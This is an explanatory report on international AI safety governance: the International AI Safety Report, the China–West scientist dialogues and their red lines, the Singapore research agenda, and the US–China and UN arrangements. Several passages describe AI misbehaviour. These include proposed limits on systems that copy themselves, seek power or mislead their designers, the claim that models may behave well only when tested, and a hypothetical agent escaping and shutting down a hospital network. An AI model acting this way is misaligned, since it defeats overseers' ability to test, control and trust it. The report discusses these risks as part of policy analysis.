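The project's website, quoted in *International AI Safety Report* (2025), says the report is already "informing evidence-based decisions across research and policy communities". The quoted passage gives no example of such a decision.

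The British government cited the report as a respected source when it told Parliament why it had renamed the UK institute. This shows that the government used the report, but not that the report influenced the decision, because ministers had already announced the name and the institute was already studying the risks in question.

A citation would be better evidence of influence if the organisation citing the report had also changed its plans. For example, a regulator might publish draft guidance that does not mention models recognising when they are being tested, read the report, and then publish final guidance that requires companies to check for this.

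Summit declarations are a rough test of the report's influence, because the writers timed every edition for a summit. The ministers in Seoul described severe risks in detail, but the British government had already put the subject on the agenda at Bletchley, so it is hard to say how much the interim edition added. The two full editions that followed came out shortly before summits whose joint texts described no severe risks.

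Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible for information technology, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition. He praised its treatment of dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises a specific response if a model reaches a specific level of danger. Less than three weeks later, his government hosted a summit in New Delhi whose declaration contained neither. The report may still have informed private conversations there, but governments did not include its main subject in their agreement.

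Most of the other visible uses are events and news coverage. Leaders of several policy organisations with government links met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the 2026 edition, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Some wanted middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to develop safety rules together. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* covered a launch at Daystar University in Kenya. In China, China Daily highlighted the report's description of a Chinese safety framework and of voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. Such coverage brings the findings to new readers, but a newspaper can choose the passages that suit its own government.

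The report may have had more influence on the UN's scientific panel. In its preliminary findings, published in July 2026, the panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may be too late if they wait until that evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This is nearly the same as the "evidence dilemma" in the AI Safety Report. Bengio has led both the panel and the report, so the idea may have spread through him rather than through the text, but a body created by the UN General Assembly is now expressing it.

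### Criticisms and replies

Some critics think the report treats safety too narrowly, as a technical problem. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), the Dutch researcher Roel Dobbe objects that the first full edition dealt mainly with technical ways to reduce risk. He also distinguishes reliability from safety. For example, a hospital chatbot might answer every question accurately, but patients could still be harmed if managers used it to replace nurses who would have noticed problems the patients didn't mention. Training the model better would not fix this, because the mistake was in how the hospital used it.

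The 2026 edition partly addresses this criticism. The chapter on solutions, called "Technical approaches to risk management" in 2025, is now called "Risk management" and has sections on institutional problems and on helping society withstand harm from AI. Dobbe is listed among the edition's informal reviewers. But the other main change was to remove bias, privacy and the environment, which left less room for harms that depend on how organisations use ordinary systems.

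That change is also relevant to an older dispute about whether the report gives too much weight to distant risks. People who worry most about present harms can reasonably complain that the writers dropped several of those harms but kept loss of control, even though they did not think current systems could cause it. The writers argue that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN panel can cover AI's broader effects. This division of labour is fair as long as governments read what both groups publish.

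Others think such reports are too cautious about severe risks, and the events of summer 2026 partly support that view. At the February launch, Bengio had already said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that people could no longer deny them entirely. The project is harder to accuse of taking one side because its contributors include both Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten human survival, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have argued that AI is better understood as a normal technology.

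Such a mixed group may find it difficult to say anything definite. For instance, the 2026 edition says that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This may be an honest account of what experts know, but a minister cannot plan much around it. The forecasts and scenarios in that edition partly address this problem by showing readers what each possibility would involve.

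Bengio is much blunter when he speaks for himself. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he said that AI companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions". The difference in tone suggests that the report is not simply a statement of his opinions. But readers who disagree with him may still wonder how neutral a chair with such strong views can be, especially as he has final say over the text.

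Bengio, Clare and Prunkl accept that a yearly report is too slow, and in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* they gave this as their reason for starting to publish updates between editions. The updates shorten the delay, but writing and review still take time. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a figure that was correct at the evidence cut-off will be too low by a factor of eight a year later.

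When a topic is changing quickly, a short assessment of a single event may be more useful than another general update. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident about two months later, while world leaders were gathering in New York. It released the brief unedited to publish it while governments were still deciding how to respond.

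## What have the scientists' own dialogues and joint research programmes achieved?

Scientists from China and the West have signed five joint statements on the dangers of advanced AI since October 2023, and researchers from 13 countries have contributed to a shared research agenda. Senior officials have met the scientists, and a UN agency has cited two of the statements. But there is no public sign that any government has adopted the limits on AI that the scientists proposed. In September, a related campaign for an international agreement by the end of 2026 was still asking governments to start negotiating.

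### How a track-two dialogue works

Diplomats speak for their governments, so they have to be careful about what they propose. If a Chinese diplomat suggests a limit on AI models, American diplomats may see it as a trap, and the Chinese diplomat's superiors may object. Scientists can suggest the same limit in a personal capacity, and a government that dislikes it can ignore it without embarrassment.

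The scientists first agree on a text and then explain it to officials at home. If the officials find its ideas useful, those ideas may later appear in official negotiations, often without credit to the scientists. This last step matters most, but outsiders can rarely observe it.

The Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, which began in 1957, show what good evidence of influence looks like. In 1962, Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested using sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to catch secret underground nuclear tests. That December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy and offered to accept three such stations. The two governments still could not agree on inspections, and their 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

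In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista also credits such contacts with helping to persuade Soviet leaders that missile defences could be dangerous. A treaty limiting those defences followed in 1972. But American officials had made the same argument directly to Soviet leaders, so the scientists' share of the credit is uncertain.

Historians of the nuclear scientists' dialogues had letters, archives and interviews to work with, whereas the AI dialogues are only three years old. The AI scientists also have a harder task in one respect. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, but companies make frontier AI, so the scientists have to persuade companies as well as governments.

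### Five meetings, from red lines to cyberattacks

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) follow the Pugwash model fairly closely. The table lists some signatories of each statement. For the first four meetings, the names come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

| Meeting | From China | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song |
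| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Zhang, Fu Ying, Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI | Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton |
| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan | Bengio, Russell, Hinton, Mary Robinson |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan, Zhu Yibo of Stepfun | Bengio, Russell, Hinton, Sam Bowman of Anthropic |
| London, April 2026 | Yao, Zhang | Bengio, Russell |

Some participants have close ties to government but do not speak for one. Fu Ying is a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland. Such people can get a statement read by officials who would not read a computer science paper.

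The scientists who met at Ditchley Park released their first statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit. The text appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. It asks governments to require developers to register models above a certain level of capability and submit to independent audits. It also calls for "red lines", limits that would force the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, including all its copies. It does not say what the limits should be, and nobody could reliably shut down every copy of a model that people had already downloaded.

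**Beijing.** Five months later, the scientists filled in the first gap. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to make copies of itself or upgrade itself unless people explicitly agree and take part;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
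- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

Three of these lines limit what a system is *able* to do, which is much stricter than limiting what it does. A model that could carry out a damaging cyberattack would cross the line even if it had never done so. GPT-5.5, which completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in 2026, arguably crossed it. But the statement doesn't specify a test that would settle the question, and no existing body has the authority to rule on it.

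The scientists proposed enforcing the lines through international auditors, who would check each country's AI rules. A country that failed would lose access to global markets. This would give governments a strong reason to comply, but the United States and China would first have to let outsiders judge their laws.

The third IDAIS statement, issued in Venice, dealt more with institutions. In the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the scientists proposed an international body that would bring together national safety authorities to agree on model registration, incident reports and emergency plans. Once a model passed an "early-warning threshold", a level of ability set below the red line, its developer would have to show that it was safe before deploying it. The developer would do this by submitting a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince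 other scientists.

They also asked for research on verification, meaning ways for one country to check another's claims. If two countries agreed to declare every very large training run, neither would have much reason to trust the other's declarations. Devices built into AI chips might record how the chips were used without revealing the model. The scientists wanted governments and philanthropists to fund the development of such methods, which would have to work before any treaty could rely on them.

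**Shanghai.** In July 2025, the signatories wrote that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They again asked for red lines, this time for actions that AI must never take. Developers can accept limits on behaviour more easily than limits on capability, because they may still build very capable models. But limits on behaviour are harder to check before release, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

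**London.** The fifth statement, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published in full in May 2026, is the narrowest and most urgent. Its signatories predict that people or groups with minimal resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They want governments and developers to agree on cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put them in "a legal compact" rather than rely on voluntary promises. They also want mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that suppliers can spot anyone trying to make a dangerous virus.

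This narrower focus may help win government support. The US and China compete over AI, but neither wants a criminal group to be able to shut down its hospitals. Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, appears in London mostly as a later risk to prepare for.

### Who listened?

There is fairly good evidence that Chinese officials heard the scientists' proposals. After the Beijing meeting, the participants presented their red lines to senior officials and company leaders. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though FAR.AI's chief executive signed the statement and the officials gave no public account of their own.

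In July 2025, Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the Politburo's 24 members. The official summaries do not reveal which safety risks they discussed, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines, and Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, met the scientists there. Both companies later signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the dialogue may have made them more willing to do so, but neither has published the framework it promised.

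The statements also show agreement among people who chose to take part. Most of the best-known signatories return each time, and they already considered the risks severe. Other leading researchers disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued that the AI security incidents of 2026 mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. When Chinese and American scientists sign the same warning, it shows that their nationalities do not prevent agreement, but not what most researchers in either country think.

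### The Singapore Consensus

A research agenda requires less of governments than a red line does, so more people can sign it. On 26 April 2025, the Singaporean government brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries to agree on which safety problems most needed research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) sets out the result.

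A committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, wrote a first draft based on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen existing lists of research priorities. It sent the draft to all participants and revised it several times after written comments and discussion. The final text covers only technical research, not policy.

It divides the research into three areas:

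- **Assessing risk:** measuring how severe and how likely a harm is, for instance by developing tests that give the same result when someone repeats them.
- **Building trustworthy systems:** deciding what a system should do, designing it to do that, and checking that it does.
- **Control after release:** monitoring systems in use, stepping in when something goes wrong, and helping society adapt.

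Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as well as the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. But they took part as individuals, so none of these organisations formally endorsed the text.

The main argument for cooperation is that rivals can share some safety research with little harm to themselves. Tegmark and colleagues compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information on aviation safety. They give agreed risk thresholds as one example, since a company can explain when a model would be too dangerous without giving away secrets.

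The argument is weaker for other topics. A second edition, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in July 2026, says that doubts about the reliability of AI agents are holding back their adoption. A company that solved that problem would have a better product to sell, so it would have a reason to keep its method secret. Research on how models might help with weapons or cyberattacks is also hard to share, because the results could help an attacker.

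The second edition drew on a meeting in May 2026 and had contributors from 13 countries. It gave a separate, fourth area to "societal resilience", which means preparing society to cope when prevention fails. It also came with ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it. The new contributors included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, while the Chinese contributors to the first edition had come mainly from universities and research institutes. Neither edition lists a contributor from CAISI.

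It is unclear whether funders or institutes follow the agenda. If the UK institute funds research on one of the agenda's priorities, that alone is weak evidence that it does, because the first edition drew on the institute's own list of priorities. The second edition also points to a limit of any research agenda, saying that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

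### The red lines campaign and its deadline

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It asked governments for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Bengio, Russell and Zeng Yi, who had all signed the Beijing statement, supported the call.

Supporters of red lines had not yet agreed on where to draw them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes an expert workshop in Athens that identified seven areas for possible red lines. They included loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but also autonomous control of critical infrastructure and violations of human rights. The specific proposals had notable support but not full consensus. Adding an area might attract new supporters, but it would also give some government another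 reason to refuse.

A year after its launch, the campaign had gained political support, but treaty talks had not begun. In September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, 22 political leaders signed a statement on controlling frontier models. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, they asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crossed a threshold. They did not specify thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories.

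On 24 September, a civil society statement recalled the campaign's deadline and urged governments to open negotiations "now" (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026)). Three months before that deadline, governments had not begun the negotiations that the campaign had hoped they would finish by then. President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulation, according to El Cronista's *UN*.

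On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries made another, more specific request. They proposed an international body to set standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious incidents (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026)). On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). Even if countries meet his timetable, the framework will arrive almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

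Many governments also have other priorities. Brookings reports that consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

### Joint money and joint research

The UK institute's Alignment Project pays researchers to work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It started in July 2025 with about £15 million and partners including the Canadian institute, the American funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

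These are fairly small sums. If the whole £27 million had gone to those 60 projects, they would have received an average of £450,000 each. The Ditchley and Beijing statements had called on AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety. For Northgate, the hypothetical company from the first section, a research and development budget of £3 billion would mean spending at least £1 billion on safety, about 37 times the fund.

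The project has still paid people to do the research, which the dialogues could not do. It is too early to judge their results, since such research often takes more than a year. AI companies help pay for this research into the safety of their own products, which is a potential conflict of interest, though having a government institute run the programme reduces that problem. No Chinese organisation was among the announced partners, so the money crosses borders mainly between countries that already work closely together.

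Joint papers would be better evidence of cooperation than joint statements, because the authors have to do the research together. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* found that American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together from 2010 to 2021 than researchers from any other two countries. But the number of joint papers grew by only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest rate in the period. These figures cover all AI research and end before ChatGPT's release, so they show that the two research communities were closely connected, but they don't show that the two cooperate on safety today.

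The Singapore Consensus is a small example of such cooperation. Its second edition had three lead writers, based at Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI. But listing the experiments the world needs is much easier than running them jointly, especially if they require access to an unreleased model or sensitive data.

### Did the scientists' ideas reach official texts?

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN agency for digital technology, cites both the Ditchley and Beijing statements. This is clear evidence that the statements have been used, but the ITU does not regulate AI companies. Most governments do not say where their ideas came from, so tracing the statements' influence on them means looking for similar wording and then asking whether it could have another source.

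The Ditchley statement and the Bletchley Declaration both warned about misuse and loss of control, but this is almost no evidence that the scientists influenced the declaration. The British government had already chosen those subjects for the summit, and the scientists published their statement only a day before it opened.

The ministers' statement from Seoul is more likely to reflect the scientists' influence. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers warned about models that help people make weapons, deceive people or copy themselves without permission. All three dangers are on the scientists' list. However, AI companies and their testers were already studying in 2023 whether models could copy themselves, so the ministers and the scientists may have taken that idea from the same source. China did not sign the ministers' statement, even though more than half of the Beijing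 signatories were Chinese.

The closest match in China is a framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including self-replication, deception and cyberattacks, and the laboratory then tested 18 models against it. One of the laboratory's scientists had signed the Venice statement, which proposed early-warning thresholds, but its director had already suggested "yellow lines" as warnings in July 2024, two months before Venice. The framework also resembles those of Western companies. The dialogues probably helped spread these ideas, but they were not the only route.

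President Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 has attracted the most attention. He urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for early warning and emergency response systems, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Scientists had called for much the same measures in the Venice statement. MIRI, an American non-profit that campaigns for international limits on AI, presents the speech as a sign that China is willing to cooperate.

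Chinese officials also talk about early warning and emergency response when they discuss floods and epidemics, so that wording is weak evidence of influence. "Loss of control" is more distinctive. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, describes the speech as Xi's first known mention of that risk in AI. But it expresses doubt that he meant what safety researchers mean by the term. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal had suggested a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's own judgement and power. If Xi had that in mind, he was using wording similar to the scientists' for a broader idea.

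The 22 leaders' statement of September 2026 is the closest in substance to the scientists' proposals. It proposes an institution that would combine standards, verification and capability thresholds, as the scientists had suggested in Venice two years earlier. But the leaders also cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around safeguards and broken into real computer systems. Those incidents may have prompted them to act, while the scientists' earlier work gave them a proposal to use.

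Unusual demands are more useful for tracing influence because fewer people could have thought of them independently. The scientists' most distinctive request was the one-third share for safety research, which none of the four summits' joint texts includes.

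## Which countries take part, and what do China and the United Nations do?

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, but the two countries often join different arrangements. China is not in the Network. The US government did not back the latest International AI Safety Report and voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents, but by mid-November they had not said publicly which incidents they would report to each other.

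### Who is inside and who is outside?

| Arrangement | Members | United States | China | India | African countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint texts of the four summits | Different at each summit | Signed at all but Paris | Signed at all but Seoul | Signed at all four | Kenya and Rwanda signed at all four |
| The Network | Nine countries and the European Commission | Member | Outside | Outside | Kenya |
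| International AI Safety Report, 2026 advisory panel | Nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Outside, after nominating someone in 2025 | Nominee | Nominee | Nominees from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda |
| UN scientific panel | 40 people serving as individuals | Government voted against; Americans serve | Chinese members | Indian member | Members from several countries |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN member states | Member state, but rejects global governance of AI | Member state | Member state | All |
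| US–China AI dialogue | Two governments | Member | Member | Outside | None |

Taking part means something different in each row. A government that signs a summit text makes a political promise, while one that nominates an adviser to the scientific report can only comment on a draft. The Americans on the UN panel do not represent the US government, which opposed the panel's appointment. Only the Network's members regularly run tests together.

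### Why does the Network have ten members, and why not China?

Most of the Network's members signed the statement of intent to develop it, which the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul. The ten members that launched the Network six months later were the same signatories without Germany and Italy, which the European Commission can represent, and with the addition of Kenya. Technical capacity was evidently not a condition of entry, since Australia and Kenya joined before they had institutes. Having an institute does not automatically make a country a member either, as India has one and is still outside the Network.

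This history partly explains China's absence. China signed neither of the Seoul texts, and in November 2024 it had no body that presented itself as a counterpart to the institutes. The United States, which hosted the launch, was also restricting China's access to advanced AI chips. These explanations are inferences from the order of events, and they account for China's absence at the founding better than its absence in the two years since. China now has such a body, but CAISI says it takes part in the Network partly to "counter authoritarian influence", so the United States would probably have to change its position before China could join.

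The Network can still examine some Chinese models without China's help. Several leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, and CAISI has assessed models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. But outsiders lack the inside help that British testers get from OpenAI and Anthropic, and they see the model only after its release, when anyone can download it.

**Kenya**, the only African member, has contributed mainly through the joint exercises. It took part in the test of safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili, and helped analyse the hacking tests on agents. Swahili was one of the model's weak languages in the Network's pilot, and a member with many Swahili speakers can improve a test in ways that a better-funded institute in London or Tokyo would find difficult.

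Kenya alone cannot represent Africa. The pilot also found weak results in Yoruba, which is spoken mainly in Nigeria, a country that is not a member of the Network. Kenya is also outside the Five Eyes alliance, through which Britain and Canada plan to share their most sensitive findings. In its article on networks of institutes, the Atlantic Council warns that evaluation methods from a handful of countries do not always capture how AI performs elsewhere. It suggests regional networks that develop their own expertise and contribute it to shared international standards, and gives the Smart Africa AI Council as an early example of regional cooperation. Kenya could then bring its neighbours' results to the Network as well as its own, though this would require money and staff that membership does not provide.

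### What does India's institute do?

The Indian government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 as part of its IndiaAI programme. The institute uses a "hub and spoke" model, in which a small centre coordinates research at universities and other partners. The programme has funded projects on subjects such as detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and "machine unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model.

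This agenda fits the view India took as host of the New Delhi summit, that AI policy should start from how people use the technology. It is less like the work of the UK institute, which concentrates on how the most capable models could be misused. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 gave India's institute an advisory role, so, like most of the Network's members, it has no power over companies.

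The Network's AI judge proved unreliable in some languages, including Telugu, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers. India could supply the Network with reviewers for Telugu and for many other languages that the members have not tested.

### China's association and its cooperation organisation

In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, Chinese research organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Several of the people behind it, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, also take part in the scientists' unofficial dialogues.

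The association is a coalition of existing bodies, so it is not directly comparable with the UK institute, which has its own testing staff. One of its main uses is to give foreign officials and researchers a Chinese partner to talk to. It held a forum on AI development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Its members do the technical work. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models, which is evidence of that laboratory's abilities but not that the association adds much to them.

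The Chinese state also checks AI services before release, but through its regulators. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public has to assess its security and register it with the internet regulator. These checks deal largely with content, including political content, whereas Western institutes look mainly for dangerous capabilities. Unlike the voluntary tests in Britain and the United States, the Chinese checks are required by law. Anyone who looked only at the association would therefore underestimate how much control the Chinese government has over its companies.

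China's larger diplomatic project is a World AI Cooperation Organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the same Shanghai conference in July 2025, with the city as its likely headquarters, and President Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. China presented it as a way to coordinate AI rules and help developing countries share in the technology. At the end of 2025 it was still a proposal and had achieved only some diplomatic attention.

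China's foreign ministry uses the same argument against groups that exclude it. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft and illegal transfer. etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed "small circles". The position suits China, which would have more influence in an organisation based in Shanghai than in one convened by the United States, but countries without a frontier developer may still agree with it.

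The nine partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Together with the United States, they include six of the Network's ten members. According to etnet, the signatories plan a joint working group on subjects including AI security and resilience. Those six governments may therefore soon discuss safety in a forum built for competition with China, which could make it even harder for the Network to invite China later.

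### What did Washington and Beijing agree?

On 24 September 2026, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. The two governments had already held official talks on AI outside those consultations, in Geneva in May 2024.

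Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to an ongoing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, China's foreign ministry described the first as a "China-US AI Dialogue" to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House described much the same arrangements but called the technology "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on that term, but China's statement used "AI".

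The American side later described a more ambitious agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list these areas, so they may be American goals rather than shared ones.

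If the two countries did exchange testing methods, they would be doing part of the Network's work outside it. American and Chinese testers could each explain how they stop a model from cheating, for example, without revealing anything about a particular company's product. It would be odd for CAISI to share such methods with Beijing while resisting Chinese membership of a group that publishes them, but governments often find it easier to deal with a rival directly than to admit it to a group of partners.

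#### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The next day, Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. But neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

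The lack of a text matters because Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first spoke of "any military decisions", and then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would bar a ship's defences from shooting down an incoming missile on their own, while the second would probably allow it, because one interception is hardly a major operation. The Chinese account mentions human control only in general terms, so it does not show which version Xi had in mind. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed on a narrower and clearer point, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

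Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. A rule that a human must be "involved" would do little to prevent this, since an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would satisfy it.

#### Did the November exchange take place?

The two governments had promised another round of the dialogue soon, and the White House expected it by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). 聯合新聞網 gives the 27th as the confirmed date, apparently meaning 27 November. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen does not seem to have counted as that round, because five days later a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as due that month.

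It is still unconfirmed whether the delegations met on the 27th, so the confirmed results of the dialogue are one session in September and an agreement to create a channel. Abiri suggests the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would bring the dialogue closer to the subject of the Seoul commitments.

#### What would the channel need?

A hotline helps only if each side knows when to use it. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the line on each side. As of mid-November, according to EconoTimes, neither side had publicly answered such questions or said what either should do after an alert.

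In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, analysts suggest what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

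The main reason to have a channel is to distinguish accidents from attacks, but the difference is hard to prove. Suppose Northgate is an American company, and an agent it is testing escapes and shuts down a hospital network in Wuhan. Chinese officials see an attack coming from American computers. If Washington calls within an hour to explain that it was an accident, Beijing has to decide whether to believe it, since a real attacker would say the same thing. Washington could support its account with technical records, but those might reveal how Northgate's model works or how American agencies monitor it.

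The US government also has to know about the accident before it can warn anyone. Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 already requires such reports, but they go to the state government. Even its 24-hour deadline for the most urgent cases could be too slow for a crisis between two nuclear powers.

Triolo suggests that technical staff could run the channel through existing AI safety institutions. CAISI has the expertise and knows the companies, but it has few staff to spare. A channel between trade officials would be quicker to set up, but those officials would need someone else to tell them what a model had done.

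#### How far can it go?

The United States and China are competing hard while they talk. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said in an interview that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. He still sees value in a dialogue that helps each side understand the risks.

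That seems a fair assessment of the record so far. An incident channel does not require either side to slow down, share its models or trust the other's intentions. It also addresses a danger both governments face, whichever is ahead. A limit on what companies may build would be much harder to agree on, because each government would have to give up a possible advantage and then check that the other had done the same.

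### What did the United Nations create?

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies by consensus in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss it. Neither deals with military uses of AI, so the subject on which Bessent reported agreement in Shenzhen is outside their mandate.

The UN panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General chose the candidates after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer. This prevents the United States, which has far more leading AI researchers than most countries, from dominating the panel, but it also excludes some of the best-qualified candidates.

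The panel has to produce an annual summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The summary should be useful for policy but must not tell governments what to do. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads, has a similar mandate, but the UN panel covers more subjects and reports to every UN member.

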